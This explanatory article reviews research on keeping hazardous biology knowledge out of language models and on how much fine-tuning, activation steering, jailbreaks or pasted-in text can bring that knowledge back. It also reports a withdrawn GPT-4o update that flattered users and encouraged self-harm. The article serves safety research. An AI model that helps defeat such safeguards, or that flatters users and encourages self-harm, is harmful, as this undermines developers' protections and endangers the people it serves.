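# Can Prompts and Retrieval Restore Knowledge Removed from a Model's Weights?

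## What does it mean to remove knowledge from a model's weights?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The computation uses millions or billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts. Because the training text includes much of the public internet and the scientific literature, the trained model can answer questions on many subjects, including a few dangerous ones. Biology, chemistry and computer security cause the most worry because a model might help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system.

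Developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's weights during training or remove it before release. Either approach is a weight-level safeguard, meaning that it is built into the model's parameters, unlike an input filter, which runs outside the model. Whether the safeguard still protects anyone when a user pastes the missing text into the prompt or connects the model to a search engine depends on the distinction between facts stored in the weights and facts supplied in the context.

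### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

A language model with weights θ computes p(next token | c, θ), where c is the context, meaning all the text currently in the model's input. Training has the model predict each token of a passage from the ones before it and shifts θ slightly to make the true token more probable. Over the whole body of text, this amounts to minimising the sum of −log p(true token | c, θ). The model picks up facts because texts repeat them and weights that predict those texts well have to encode the facts somehow, but nobody writes a fact into a particular spot. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from θ alone. When people use the model, θ stays fixed and only c changes. In-context knowledge is information the model has only because it is in c.

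Researchers who study the difference often invent people, so that no model can have seen facts about them before. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) gives each invented person a unique name and six attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. No attribute can be inferred from any other, so a model has to recall the right answer. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) describes four small models, with 20 million to 210 million parameters, trained on biographies of the same kind, including one of an invented person named Wayne Natalie Schneider.

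A model can learn Schneider's birthday through training. At the start, when given the words "Wayne Natalie Schneider was born on", the model spreads its probability over every possible date. Training makes 100 passes over the data, each of which changes the weights, and by the end the correct date is the most probable. The experimenters check this by supplying the opening words and reading the continuation. They also ask plain questions about people's attributes, because a model may complete a familiar sentence by rote and still fail when the wording changes. The training text needs varied wording for the same reason, since with too little variety models memorise sentences instead of learning facts. Deleting every copy of the biographies after training would not remove the date from θ.

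A model can also get knowledge from its prompt. A model trained on nothing about Schneider can only guess the birthday, but if a user pastes the biography above the question, the model copies the date. The weights θ don't change, so in a new conversation without the biography the model guesses again. For that one question, though, the user could not tell this model from one that stores the date in its weights.

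### Three ways to keep a subject out

Pretraining data filtering removes documents on the unwanted subject before pretraining, the first and longest round of training, which uses general text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage filter for biological-threat material. The first stage searches for terms on a list, about 6,000 of them according to EleutherAI's blog post on the paper, and sends any document containing two or more to a small classifier. The classifier then judges whether the text concerns the subject or only shares its vocabulary. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, so accurate labelling is a bigger obstacle than computation. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the hazardous-biology classifier caught 98% of its target at a precision of 44%, meaning more than half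 of what it flagged was harmless.

Unlearning works on a finished model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, proposed a method, CUT, that retrains the model to minimise a sum of two terms:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

Both terms concern activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes as it reads. On hazardous text, the forget term pushes the activations towards those of a novice, in a direction that the researchers estimate by comparing the model's activations under a "novice" prompt and an "expert" prompt. On ordinary Wikipedia text, the retain term penalises any change from the original model's activations, and α sets the balance between the two terms. With Zephyr-7B, a small open model, accuracy on questions about biological threats fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. The score on MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5%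 to 57.0%. But the virology part of that exam fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, so the method had also removed knowledge of ordinary virology.

Knowledge localization lets the model learn the unwanted subject but confines it to one part of the network, which the developer erases after training by setting its weights to zero. Shilov and colleagues reserve that part in advance. In one experiment, they reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units, two kinds of component that make up each layer. When a training text is labeled as the unwanted subject, only the reserved weights change. When a text is labeled safe, the procedure switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Text with no clear label trains the whole network. They tested the method on two harmless subjects, Spanish in a small model trained on bilingual short stories and biology in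 a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia.

Localization is attractive because it tolerates bad labels. An unlabeled Spanish story still tends to change mainly the reserved weights, so deleting them removes much of what the model learned from it, whereas a document that a filter misses trains the whole model. In the Wikipedia experiment, the method slowed general learning by about 6%. Shilov and colleagues also found that less of the targeted knowledge leaked into the rest of the network as models grew, but they measured this in models with 8 million to 64 million parameters, which are far smaller than the models people worry about.

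Refusal training, the more familiar safeguard, teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves the knowledge in place. A model trained to refuse questions about Schneider's birthday still has the date in its weights, and a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the refusal) may bring it out. One reason Li and colleagues gave for unlearning is that a jailbroken model cannot output knowledge it does not have.

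That argument fits filtering better than unlearning. A filtered model was never trained on the removed text, but an unlearned model was, so experiments have to determine whether its knowledge is gone or only hard to reach. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of their unlearned models to test whether the right answers could still be recovered, and the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. Yet Shilov and colleagues cite several other studies in which suppressed information came back through jailbreaks, rephrased questions, or further training on something unrelated.

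### Why open release raises the stakes

Removing knowledge from a model's weights would matter much less if developers kept every model on their own servers. The company that runs a closed model sees the requests and can filter inputs and outputs, shut accounts, or withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o and went back to an earlier version after outside testers found that the update flattered users and encouraged self-harm.

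An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the control a developer gives up by releasing one. The developer can ship a filter with the model, but the filter is a separate program that anyone with the weights can choose not to run. They can also fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on a smaller set of data, and people have already published thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The developer cannot recall or change copies that others have downloaded, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was drawing over 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written.

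Only a protection in the weights themselves reliably stays with a downloaded model, and it is only as useful as its tamper resistance, which is how much deliberate alteration of weights or activations it withstands before it fails. Researchers usually express this as the number of fine-tuning steps, or the amount of text, that an attacker needs to bring the capability back. Casper and colleagues write that any safeguard fails with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that the practical aim is to make the work onerous. EleutherAI likewise hopes that filtering will hold off attackers who are short of data, but does not expect it to stop one with an unlimited supply of good text.

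Pasting a passage into a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it isn't tampering in this sense. It also requires only the equipment needed to run the model.

### Retrieval, and tests with the book open

People seldom paste the passages by hand. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) does it for them. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). Suppose a user asks for Schneider's birthday and the system has a large collection of biographies.

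1. The question serves as the query.
2. A search component, the retriever, turns the query into a vector (a list of numbers) and compares it with vectors that it has computed beforehand for every passage in the collection. Passages on the same matter get vectors that point the same way, and so score high.
3. The retriever selects the few passages with the highest scores.
4. The system joins those passages to the question, and the result is the prompt.
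5. The model reads the prompt and generates an answer.

Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and had the retriever fetch five or ten at a time. In one version of their system the probability of an answer y to a question x is

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the selected passages z. Each passage proposes answers, in other words, and counts for more the better it matched the question. They trained the retriever's query side and the model together, but far simpler arrangements work. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) took an off-the-shelf search system, put what it found next to the question, and reported large gains for smaller models. Many current systems give the model a web search tool instead of a fixed collection. The found text still ends up in the prompt.

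A small experiment by Lewis and colleagues shows how closely a model's answers follow the documents it retrieves. They listed 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the same model who held each one, giving it access to Wikipedia from one date or the other. With the 2016 collection, the model named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 collection, 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the collection and year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% or less. They retrained nothing between the two runs. However, such a system must store the collection and search it for each new question. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a way to avoid this by training retrieved material back into a parametric memory, which means a fact can move from the document collection into a model's weights.

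To separate the contribution of a model's weights from that of supplied text, researchers ask the same questions twice. In a closed-book test the model gets only the question, and in an open-book test it also gets a passage that contains the answer. Lewis and colleagues used the terms more loosely, for systems without and with a retriever, which can fail to find the answer. On a standard set of search-engine questions, a closed-book model with 11 billion parameters answered 34.5% correctly, while their RAG system, whose answering model had only 400 million, reached 44.5%. When no retrieved passage contained the answer, the RAG system was still right 11.8% of the time, presumably from its own weights, so an open-book score measures text and weights together. O'Brien and colleagues skip the search in their open-book test and always give the model the right abstract. EleutherAI compares this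 to RAG with perfect retrieval and no noisy or misleading documents, so it is a generous estimate of what a real search would supply.

### What a score on WMDP-Bio measures

A public test of real weapons knowledge would itself be a hazard, so Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which tests related but less dangerous knowledge. Its questions cover precursors to the hazardous knowledge, closely related topics, and individual components of it. The biology section, WMDP-Bio, consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on six topics, including viral vectors, which are also used in gene therapy, and the history of bioweapons. The first version had 1,520 questions, and the set in current use has 1,273, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning.

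There is some evidence that the proxy tracks sensitive knowledge. While compiling the questions, Li and colleagues took out 122 that touched on sensitive information and kept them private. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This evidence is limited, because both sets came from the same process and used the same multiple-choice format.

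Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks knowledge it would need to help with an attack. A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. It may also have memorised sentences from the open-access papers behind many of the questions. The test also does not require a model to look at an image, use a tool, or help someone fix a failed laboratory procedure.

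A middling score on a multiple-choice test may also reflect test-taking habits more than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, nearly twice the rate of blind guessing, without any knowledge of biology. They therefore used two stricter versions. One keeps only the 868 questions that resisted guessing by three other language models shown only the options. The other has 1,076 questions and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing the options together. Scores from the original and stricter versions are not comparable.

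Even the safer inference, from a low score to missing knowledge, applies only to the weights. Researchers normally run WMDP-Bio as a closed-book test, so a score near 25% doesn't show what the same model can do with a virology paper in its prompt.

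## How well does removal hold when someone retrains the model?

A low closed-book score does not mean lasting protection if a little fine-tuning can reverse it. Safeguards that developers add after training tend to fail in this way. O'Brien and colleagues review studies in which several hundred fine-tuning steps, and often far fewer, were enough to undo them. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after each batch of text.) Their own paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tests whether it is harder to teach a model knowledge it never had than to restore knowledge that was suppressed.

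### Models that never read the papers

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages. The last 50 billion, a stage they call annealing, contained far more science because half came from academic papers, encyclopedia articles and question-and-answer material, and only half from web pages. The models have the same design and amount of training, and differ only in what the filter took out of the training data.

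The researchers used 24,453 papers that Li and colleagues had gathered for WMDP as examples of the text the filter should remove. A language model extracted technical terms from the papers. A term stayed on the blocklist only if at least 40% of its appearances were in these papers rather than in papers on general biology. Because such knowledge also appears outside journal articles, the researchers had a language model rewrite the papers as lectures, exams and popular articles, and trained the second-stage classifier on those as well.

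The filter had a strong and a weak version. The strong version uses no classifier and deletes every document with two or more blocklisted terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the first stretch of training and 9.36% in the annealing stage. The weak version applies the same rule to the first stretch but passes the flagged annealing documents to the classifier, which reduced the share deleted in that stage to 4.96%. The blocklist alone has a precision of 44%, a figure that Shilov and colleagues mistakenly attribute to the classifier, so much of what the strong version deleted was probably harmless.

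### What the closed-book scores show

Models can guess many WMDP-Bio answers from the options alone, so O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of the test. Three language models that saw only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%, about twice the rate of chance. For the first version, the researchers removed the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly, which left 868.

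The second version hides the options. For each candidate answer a, which is n tokens long, the researchers compute

score(a) = (1/n) · Σ log p(aₜ | question, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

and count the answer with the highest score as the model's choice. Without the division by n, long answers would lose simply for being long. The researchers dropped 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers.

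| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | Other 868 questions | Options hidden (1,076 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 53% | 73% | 43% | 36% |
| Strong filter | 40% | 49% | 35% | 24% |
| Weak filter | 41% | 57% | 34% | 27% |

The filtered models fall to about 25%, the rate of chance, only in the last column. The strongly filtered model still gets half of the guessable questions right, which suggests that much of the original benchmark score did not depend on knowledge of biology. The 34% or 35% on the other 868 questions is harder to interpret. Some of it may come from knowledge that the filter missed, and some may come from guessing. The researchers removed a question only if all three models guessed it, so the set must still contain questions that one or two of them could guess, and a filtered model could presumably guess them too.

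A filtered model might also score badly because the filter removed a lot of exam-style text, leaving the model unused to multiple-choice questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the finished unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice items, after taking out any that touched on the biology the filters targeted. Both models gained two percentage points on the 868 questions, so unfamiliarity with the format explains little of the gap. The filters did no visible harm on four general benchmarks, where the unfiltered model averaged 56.1%, the strongly filtered model 55.5% and the weakly filtered model 57.9%.

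### 305 million tokens of retraining

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the papers the filter was designed to exclude. Two passes through the collection took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. This test favors the attacker because the collection includes papers that Li and colleagues drew the benchmark questions from. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout and withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after training. None of the ten earlier studies in their comparison ran an attack for more than 3,000 steps.

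The filtered models held up less well in one test. An attacker with the weights can also alter a model's activations directly while it reads a question. This raised the filtered models' scores surprisingly far on the multiple-choice version, but it did not work when the options were hidden. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that the altered activations helped the models exploit clues in the options, which would fit the table above.

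The researchers also tried to improve on filtering by teaching the models falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite the papers in two ways, once with errors a layperson would not notice and once as thorough nonsense, and mixed the results into the annealing data. This mostly failed because, although the false documents slowed relearning a little on multiple-choice questions, training on them often raised the filtered models' scores. The documents could not have taught the correct answers, so the most likely explanation is that text resembling biology, even when false, made the models better at picking plausible-sounding options.

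### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter must keep or discard a whole page, even if only two sentences are about the unwanted subject. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from snippets quoted in English pages, although its developers had meant to train it only on English. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping biology, a closely related subject. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

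A small classifier marks each token of the training text as medical or not. Rathi and Radford then multiply each token's term in the usual training sum by a weight mₜ, which is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other, and minimise

L = −Σ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

so that the model gets no practice at predicting medical words. They call this loss masking. The model still reads those words on the way to predicting later ones, however, and might learn something from them as context. A stricter variant, removal, also replaces every medical token with a blank placeholder, at the price of leaving holes in the text.

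The effective compute slowdown, C_f / C_b, measures how much filtering sets a model back. C_f is the compute used to train the filtered model, and C_b is the much smaller amount an unfiltered model would need to reach the same average loss on medical text. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was over 7,000 with token removal and around 30 with document filtering. The model trained with token removal had therefore learned about as much medicine as an unfiltered model would with roughly one seven-thousandth of the compute. Both ratios grew with model size, which is encouraging because one might expect larger models to learn more from whatever medical text the filter misses.

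The figure of 7,000 measures how well a model predicts medical text, which is what the method interferes with. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this, and they also tested their largest models on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the United States medical licensing exam. The filtered models scored around chance on these questions. Their scores on other sciences and the humanities held steady, though biology scores fell slightly with token filtering.

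A language model then graded free-form answers to common health questions. Models trained with token filtering gave much worse answers than the unfiltered model, but the paper is inconsistent about the size of the gap, so only its direction is reliable. According to the main text, the answers were 10 times less correct and 4 times less coherent and relevant, while a figure caption gives up to 20 times for correctness and 3 times for the other two. One model answered that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria" and then repeated the word "bacteria" over and over. Other answers were fluent but false, which could be worse for a patient who believed them.

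Results like these depend on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Setting the classifier to flag anything remotely suspicious partly fixed this. A large enough model can still learn ordinary subjects from the remaining text, although aggressive filtering reduces its general ability to some extent.

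### How much retraining it takes to catch up

Neither exam scores nor slowdowns show how hard the lost subject is to restore. For that, Rathi and Radford compared their filtered models with models that had learned medicine and then gone through RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), a widely used unlearning method. RMU is a close relative of CUT, and also the work of Li and colleagues. It retrains a finished model to minimise

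L = ‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

Here h stands for the activations at a chosen layer and h₀ for those of the original model. The first term moves the activations on unwanted text towards c·u, where u is a random direction and c sets the length. CUT's target was the activations of a novice, but RMU's target has no meaning, so the later layers receive nothing they can use. The second term keeps the activations on ordinary text close to h₀, as in CUT.

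Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model did. Shilov and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the 254-million-parameter model from which they had removed biology using selective gradient masking, their version of knowledge localization. For comparison, they also trained two models on filtered data. The weak filter dropped only the Wikipedia articles labeled as biology, while the strict filter also dropped those on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

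The model unlearned with RMU caught up in 50 steps, the weakly filtered model in 325, and the strictly filtered and localized models in 350 each. Each step used about 260,000 tokens of biology, so the totals were 13 million tokens for RMU, 85 million for the weak filter and 92 million for the other two. To make the two experiments comparable, the table shows amounts of text relative to the amount RMU withstood, which is set to 1.

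| Method | Medicine, 1.8 billion parameters (Rathi and Radford) | Biology, 254 million parameters (Shilov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1 | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 | 6.5 (weak), 7 (strict) |
| Token filtering, loss masking | 3 | – |
| Token filtering, removal | 13 | – |
| Knowledge localization | – | 7 |

Every method that acts during pretraining beats RMU in both experiments, but the margin for document filtering is only 1.5-fold in one and much larger in the other. The experiments differ in subject, model size and training text, and the groups may have applied RMU at different strengths, so we can't tell which margin is more typical. The 1.5-fold result is a reason for caution about the claim that filtering is "ten times more robust" than unlearning. Rathi and Radford also found that reversing a 7,000-fold setback in learning medicine takes far less than 7,000 times the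 effort. Token removal lasted only 13 times as long as RMU under retraining, because fine-tuning on concentrated medical text teaches a model medicine much faster than training on web text does.

In Shilov and colleagues' experiments, biology made up 3.7% of a training set of 3.7 billion tokens, or about 137 million tokens. The localized and strictly filtered models needed 92 million tokens to catch up, about two-thirds of that amount, so they seem to have learned the subject again. The unlearned model needed less than a tenth of the 137 million, which suggests that its weights still held some of the knowledge.

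Weaker general ability may partly explain the localized model's result. It predicted text on general subjects such as history and geography slightly worse than either filtered model did, and a worse model may learn more slowly. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with filtered models whose training they had cut short, so that all the models started with equal general ability. In the later stages of retraining, the localized model's recovery matched that of the weakly filtered one. Localization thus seems to withstand retraining about as well as filtering does, and its main advantage seems to be that it copes better with bad labels. In the bilingual experiment, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabeled, about 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from under one million tokens.

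### Why unlearning comes undone

The simplest explanation for the gap is that unlearned models still have most of the knowledge. On this view, fine-tuning usually makes a small change to a model's behaviour and leaves its existing abilities in place, so a little more fine-tuning undoes the change. A model trained on filtered data never learned the knowledge, so there is none to recover.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which an attacker would not have to search for or understand. Models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles activations on a forbidden subject, quickly regained their biothreat scores, while the filtered models' scores did not change. General encyclopedia text could hardly have taught the models specialised virology in so short a time, so the circuit-broken models must have had the knowledge all along.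 Rathi and Radford saw something similar in their own attack. The RMU models started with a substantially higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, but their loss dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, whereas the filtered models improved gradually.

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) examined models' activations to find the reason. As a model reads about a subject, its activations vary along many directions, which principal component analysis ranks by how much of the variation each accounts for. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the top directions for biothreat proxy text corresponded to broad terms such as "virus" and "RNA", and even to words like "the", which have little to do with biothreats in particular. The top 50 directions also accounted for 36% of the variation when the model read harmless text. The specific facts showed up in the low-ranked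 directions.

They then measured where different kinds of training change the weights. Within the directions they analysed, the top 50 accounted for 34% of the change made by an attacker's fine-tuning and 33% to 41% of the change made by four common unlearning methods. Much of the change made by unlearning therefore disrupts general vocabulary, while much of the specific knowledge stays intact. This disruption damages the model's other abilities, and an attacker's first few hundred examples will repair it.

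If that diagnosis is right, steering unlearning away from the top directions could make it last longer. RepSelect does this, and only about 6% of its change falls in those directions. After an attacker retrained the model, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of correct answers was still 4 to 40 times as large as that of older unlearning methods, across three models and five subjects. This is a large improvement, but the older methods were weak. The attacker in these tests also had only a few hundred short texts (282 for biology) and trained on them ten times, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' attacker had 305 million tokens. The two papers therefore don't show that unlearning has caught up with filtering, although the gap may be narrower than the comparisons with RMU suggest.

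### How far the results reach

All the filtered models are small and not very capable. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training theirs soon after the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, while Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger, scores 72% after being trained as an assistant. O'Brien and colleagues' models also handle only text and were not trained as chatbots. Shilov and colleagues' models were too weak for WMDP-Bio scores to be informative, so they relied on how well a model predicts biology articles, which may not reflect what it can do. Biology also made up a larger share of their training text than hazardous material would in anyone's training text.

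It is uncertain how well removal holds in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering leaves larger models further behind, but also that larger models need less fine-tuning to catch up, as a share of their original training. They say the first trend could reverse at some point, because a sufficiently capable model might work out a whole subject from the few samples that a filter misses. Their largest model is too small to show whether this happens.

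The stand-in subjects matter too, because medicine, Wikipedia biology and WMDP-Bio all consist of precise facts, and filtering may only work well for facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one of them trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was barely harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and a few examples in the prompt swayed it more easily. The researchers' explanation is that a fact about a virus appears in few documents, so removing those documents removes the fact, whereas a nasty tone or a willingness to comply requires no particular information. This limits filtering as a general safety method, but it is little reason not to use filtering for weapons knowledge.

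O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the resistance is also finite. They point out that an attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning has the equipment and skill to run several thousand more at little extra cost, and that a cleverer attack than theirs might need fewer steps. A shortage of good text could stop such an attacker. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 creating the WMDP questions and document collections, which are deliberately less dangerous than truly hazardous material. A collection of truly hazardous documents might be much harder to assemble, since an expert has to judge what belongs in it. But nobody has yet measured how good such a collection would have to be for fine-tuning on it to work.

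## Why can a model use knowledge it never learned?

A single sentence in the prompt may bring a missing idea back, so someone who wants the answer to one question doesn't have to retrain the model. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) call this ununlearning in *UnUnlearning*, a Google DeepMind paper. They argue that removing knowledge from a model cannot, on its own, stop people from using the model for a forbidden purpose.

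### The argument

Researchers first developed unlearning for privacy. A person asks a company to take their data out of a model, and the company succeeds if the model behaves as though it had never trained on that data. Shumailov and colleagues leave this use aside. They are concerned with content regulation, where a developer removes knowledge so that the model cannot do something, such as help to develop a weapon. Their argument against relying on removal has five steps:

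1. The developer's aim concerns what the model does when people use it, so it is not enough that the weights lack certain text.
2. The best that removal can achieve is a model that never trained on the unwanted text.
3. Such a model still has much of the simpler knowledge on which the unwanted knowledge rests, because permitted uses need it.
4. It is also capable of in-context learning, which means that it can do a task from a description in the prompt even if its training contained no such task.
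5. A user can therefore describe the missing knowledge in the prompt, and the model can combine the description with what it still knows.

The argument could fail in practice if a developer removed the simpler knowledge too, or if the model were too weak to learn much from a description.

Shumailov and colleagues define ununlearning informally, as a process in which someone uses in-context learning to give a model knowledge that a developer removed or that the model never learned. The definition therefore covers filtered models as well as unlearned ones. They also write it as a relation:

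M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

Here M is the original model and X̂ is the data the developer has identified as impermissible. The model after removal is M̂ = u(M, X̂), where u is the unlearning method. In the relation, X̂ also stands for inputs on the forbidden subject, such as questions about it. "Prompt" is the extra text the user supplies, the plus sign joins it to the question, and ≈ means the outputs are about the same. So the right extra text makes the altered model answer much as the original would. Filtering involves no u, but the models O'Brien and colleagues trained still fit the relation if M is the model trained on unfiltered data and M̂ is one trained on filtered data.

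### Cats, tigers and zebras

Shumailov and colleagues divide knowledge into axioms, which are its smallest units, and theorems, which a model derives from them. Their example has six axioms (ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops) and three theorems:

- A cat has ears, eyes and a tail.
- A tiger is a cat that is big and striped.
- A zebra is big and striped, and it gallops.

Suppose a developer forbids any discussion of tigers and removes the concept perfectly from a model. The model still has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped". If a user writes "A tiger is a big, striped cat", the model can answer questions about tigers again. It can even infer things the sentence doesn't mention, such as that a tiger has a tail, because cats have tails. The developer could prevent this by removing "striped" as well, but then the model would also lose the concept of a zebra, which the developer didn't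 want to forbid.

How the concept went missing makes no difference. Exact unlearning, the strictest kind, guarantees a model indistinguishable from one retrained without the unwanted data. A model that never trained on tigers meets that standard by construction, and the same sentence still works on it. The user exploits the model's general ability to take in new text and reason from it. A developer can hardly remove that ability, since people also need it when they ask a model about a report written last week. Shilov and colleagues expect their own method, knowledge localization, to be as vulnerable as filtering is, and recommend it as one layer of defence among several.

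### Drawing out knowledge and supplying it

Some prompts can bring back a missing answer only if it is still in the weights, so they are not evidence for this argument. The birthday of Wayne Natalie Schneider, the invented person, illustrates how these prompts differ from those that are.

Suppose a model learned Schneider's birthday and a developer then tried to make it unlearn the date. A user lists five other people with their birthdays and asks for Schneider's. This is few-shot prompting, which places a few solved examples before the question. The list contains nothing about Schneider, so if the model gives the right date, the date must have come from its weights. The unlearning only hid the date, and the prompt recovered it. A model that was never trained on Schneider's birthday would learn from the same list that the answer should be a date, and would guess one.

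If the user pastes in the biography, the prompt supplies the missing fact. In the tiger example, the prompt supplies a definition, and the model derives the rest. Both methods work even on a model that lacks the knowledge, provided it can read and reason well enough. Prompts that only draw out knowledge still in the weights can't work on such a model. So when few-shot prompting succeeds against an unlearned model, it shows that the unlearning left some of it there, but it isn't evidence about filtering.

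### A model made to forget Harry Potter

An early experiment shows how easily the two effects get mixed up. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, forget the Harry Potter books by fine-tuning it on text that replaced the books' distinctive names and details with generic content. Asked to complete "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the original model named Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, while the fine-tuned model answered "a talking cat and a dragon".

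Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, then tried to get the books back. In the test they call in-context relearning, they put either the first few lines of the first book or a general summary of the series into the prompt. They wanted to revive suppressed knowledge that the added text did not contain. Their measure was Familiarity, a score devised by Eldan and Russinovich. GPT-4 grades each of the model's completions from 0 to 3, according to how clearly it shows knowledge of the books that was not already in the prompt, and

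Familiarity = (n₃ + 0.2 · n₂) / N

where n₃ and n₂ are the numbers of completions graded 3 and 2, and N is the number of all completions. Without added text the altered model scored 0.09, which was 77% below the original model. Both the opening lines and the summaries raised its score and brought it closer to the original.

The added text most likely drew out knowledge that was still in the model. Lynch and colleagues also put together 1,239 trivia questions about the books. The altered model did about as well on them as the original, and better when the questions called for short written answers. Simple classifiers that read the models' activations identified the right answers to easy questions equally well for both models. Lynch and colleagues suspect that the Familiarity metric made the unlearning method look more effective than it was, because the method trains a model to avoid the books'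 vocabulary and Familiarity scores rise when a model uses that vocabulary.

The in-context test alone could not have shown whether the summaries drew out knowledge left in the model or supplied it. Lynch and colleagues tried to keep the answers out of their summaries, but even the short summary names Hogwarts, Lord Voldemort and Harry's two friends. A model with no remaining knowledge of the books could have copied some of those names into its completions and perhaps earned a higher grade. Telling the two apart requires a comparison with a model that was certainly never trained on the books, which Lynch and colleagues did not have in 2024.

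Later attempts to draw out unlearned knowledge have had mixed results. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changing only the prompt could recover supposedly unlearned knowledge. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes an experiment on Yi-6B, another open model, using gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse to make the unwanted text less probable. Unlearning cut the model's score on the target material from 78.90 to 0.00, and five solved examples in the prompt raised it only to 0.01. Further training of the weights did restore the knowledge. Few-shot prompting is therefore an unreliable way to undo unlearning, and a failed attempt is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

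### How much does the user have to supply?

*UnUnlearning* argues convincingly that a user can restore knowledge wherever the building blocks and the reasoning remain. But Shumailov and colleagues report no experiment (O'Brien and colleagues later measured the effect in filtered models) and do not say how much text the user would need. Their relation does not limit the prompt's length or define how close the two outputs must be. Any model that can copy would satisfy it if the prompt contained the complete answer. The claim is interesting only when the prompt is much shorter, or much easier to find, than the knowledge it restores.

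Knowledge of tigers is easy to restore because the model has lost so little. A user could leave out the definition and ask about big, striped cats. But nothing else a model knows implies Schneider's birthday, so the user must supply the date itself, and a hundred people's birthdays would require a hundred dates. Scientific subjects contain both sorts of knowledge. A student can derive some results from general principles, but has to look up the properties of a particular virus because nobody could deduce them. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that models cannot solve every task perfectly from a description.

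How much information a user has to supply also depends on how much was removed. In the paper's second example, a developer deletes every use of the word "bomb" from the training data but leaves the chemistry, and a user then describes a bomb without naming it. Real filters remove far more than one word, so a user of a filtered model may have to supply some of the background as well as the missing fact.

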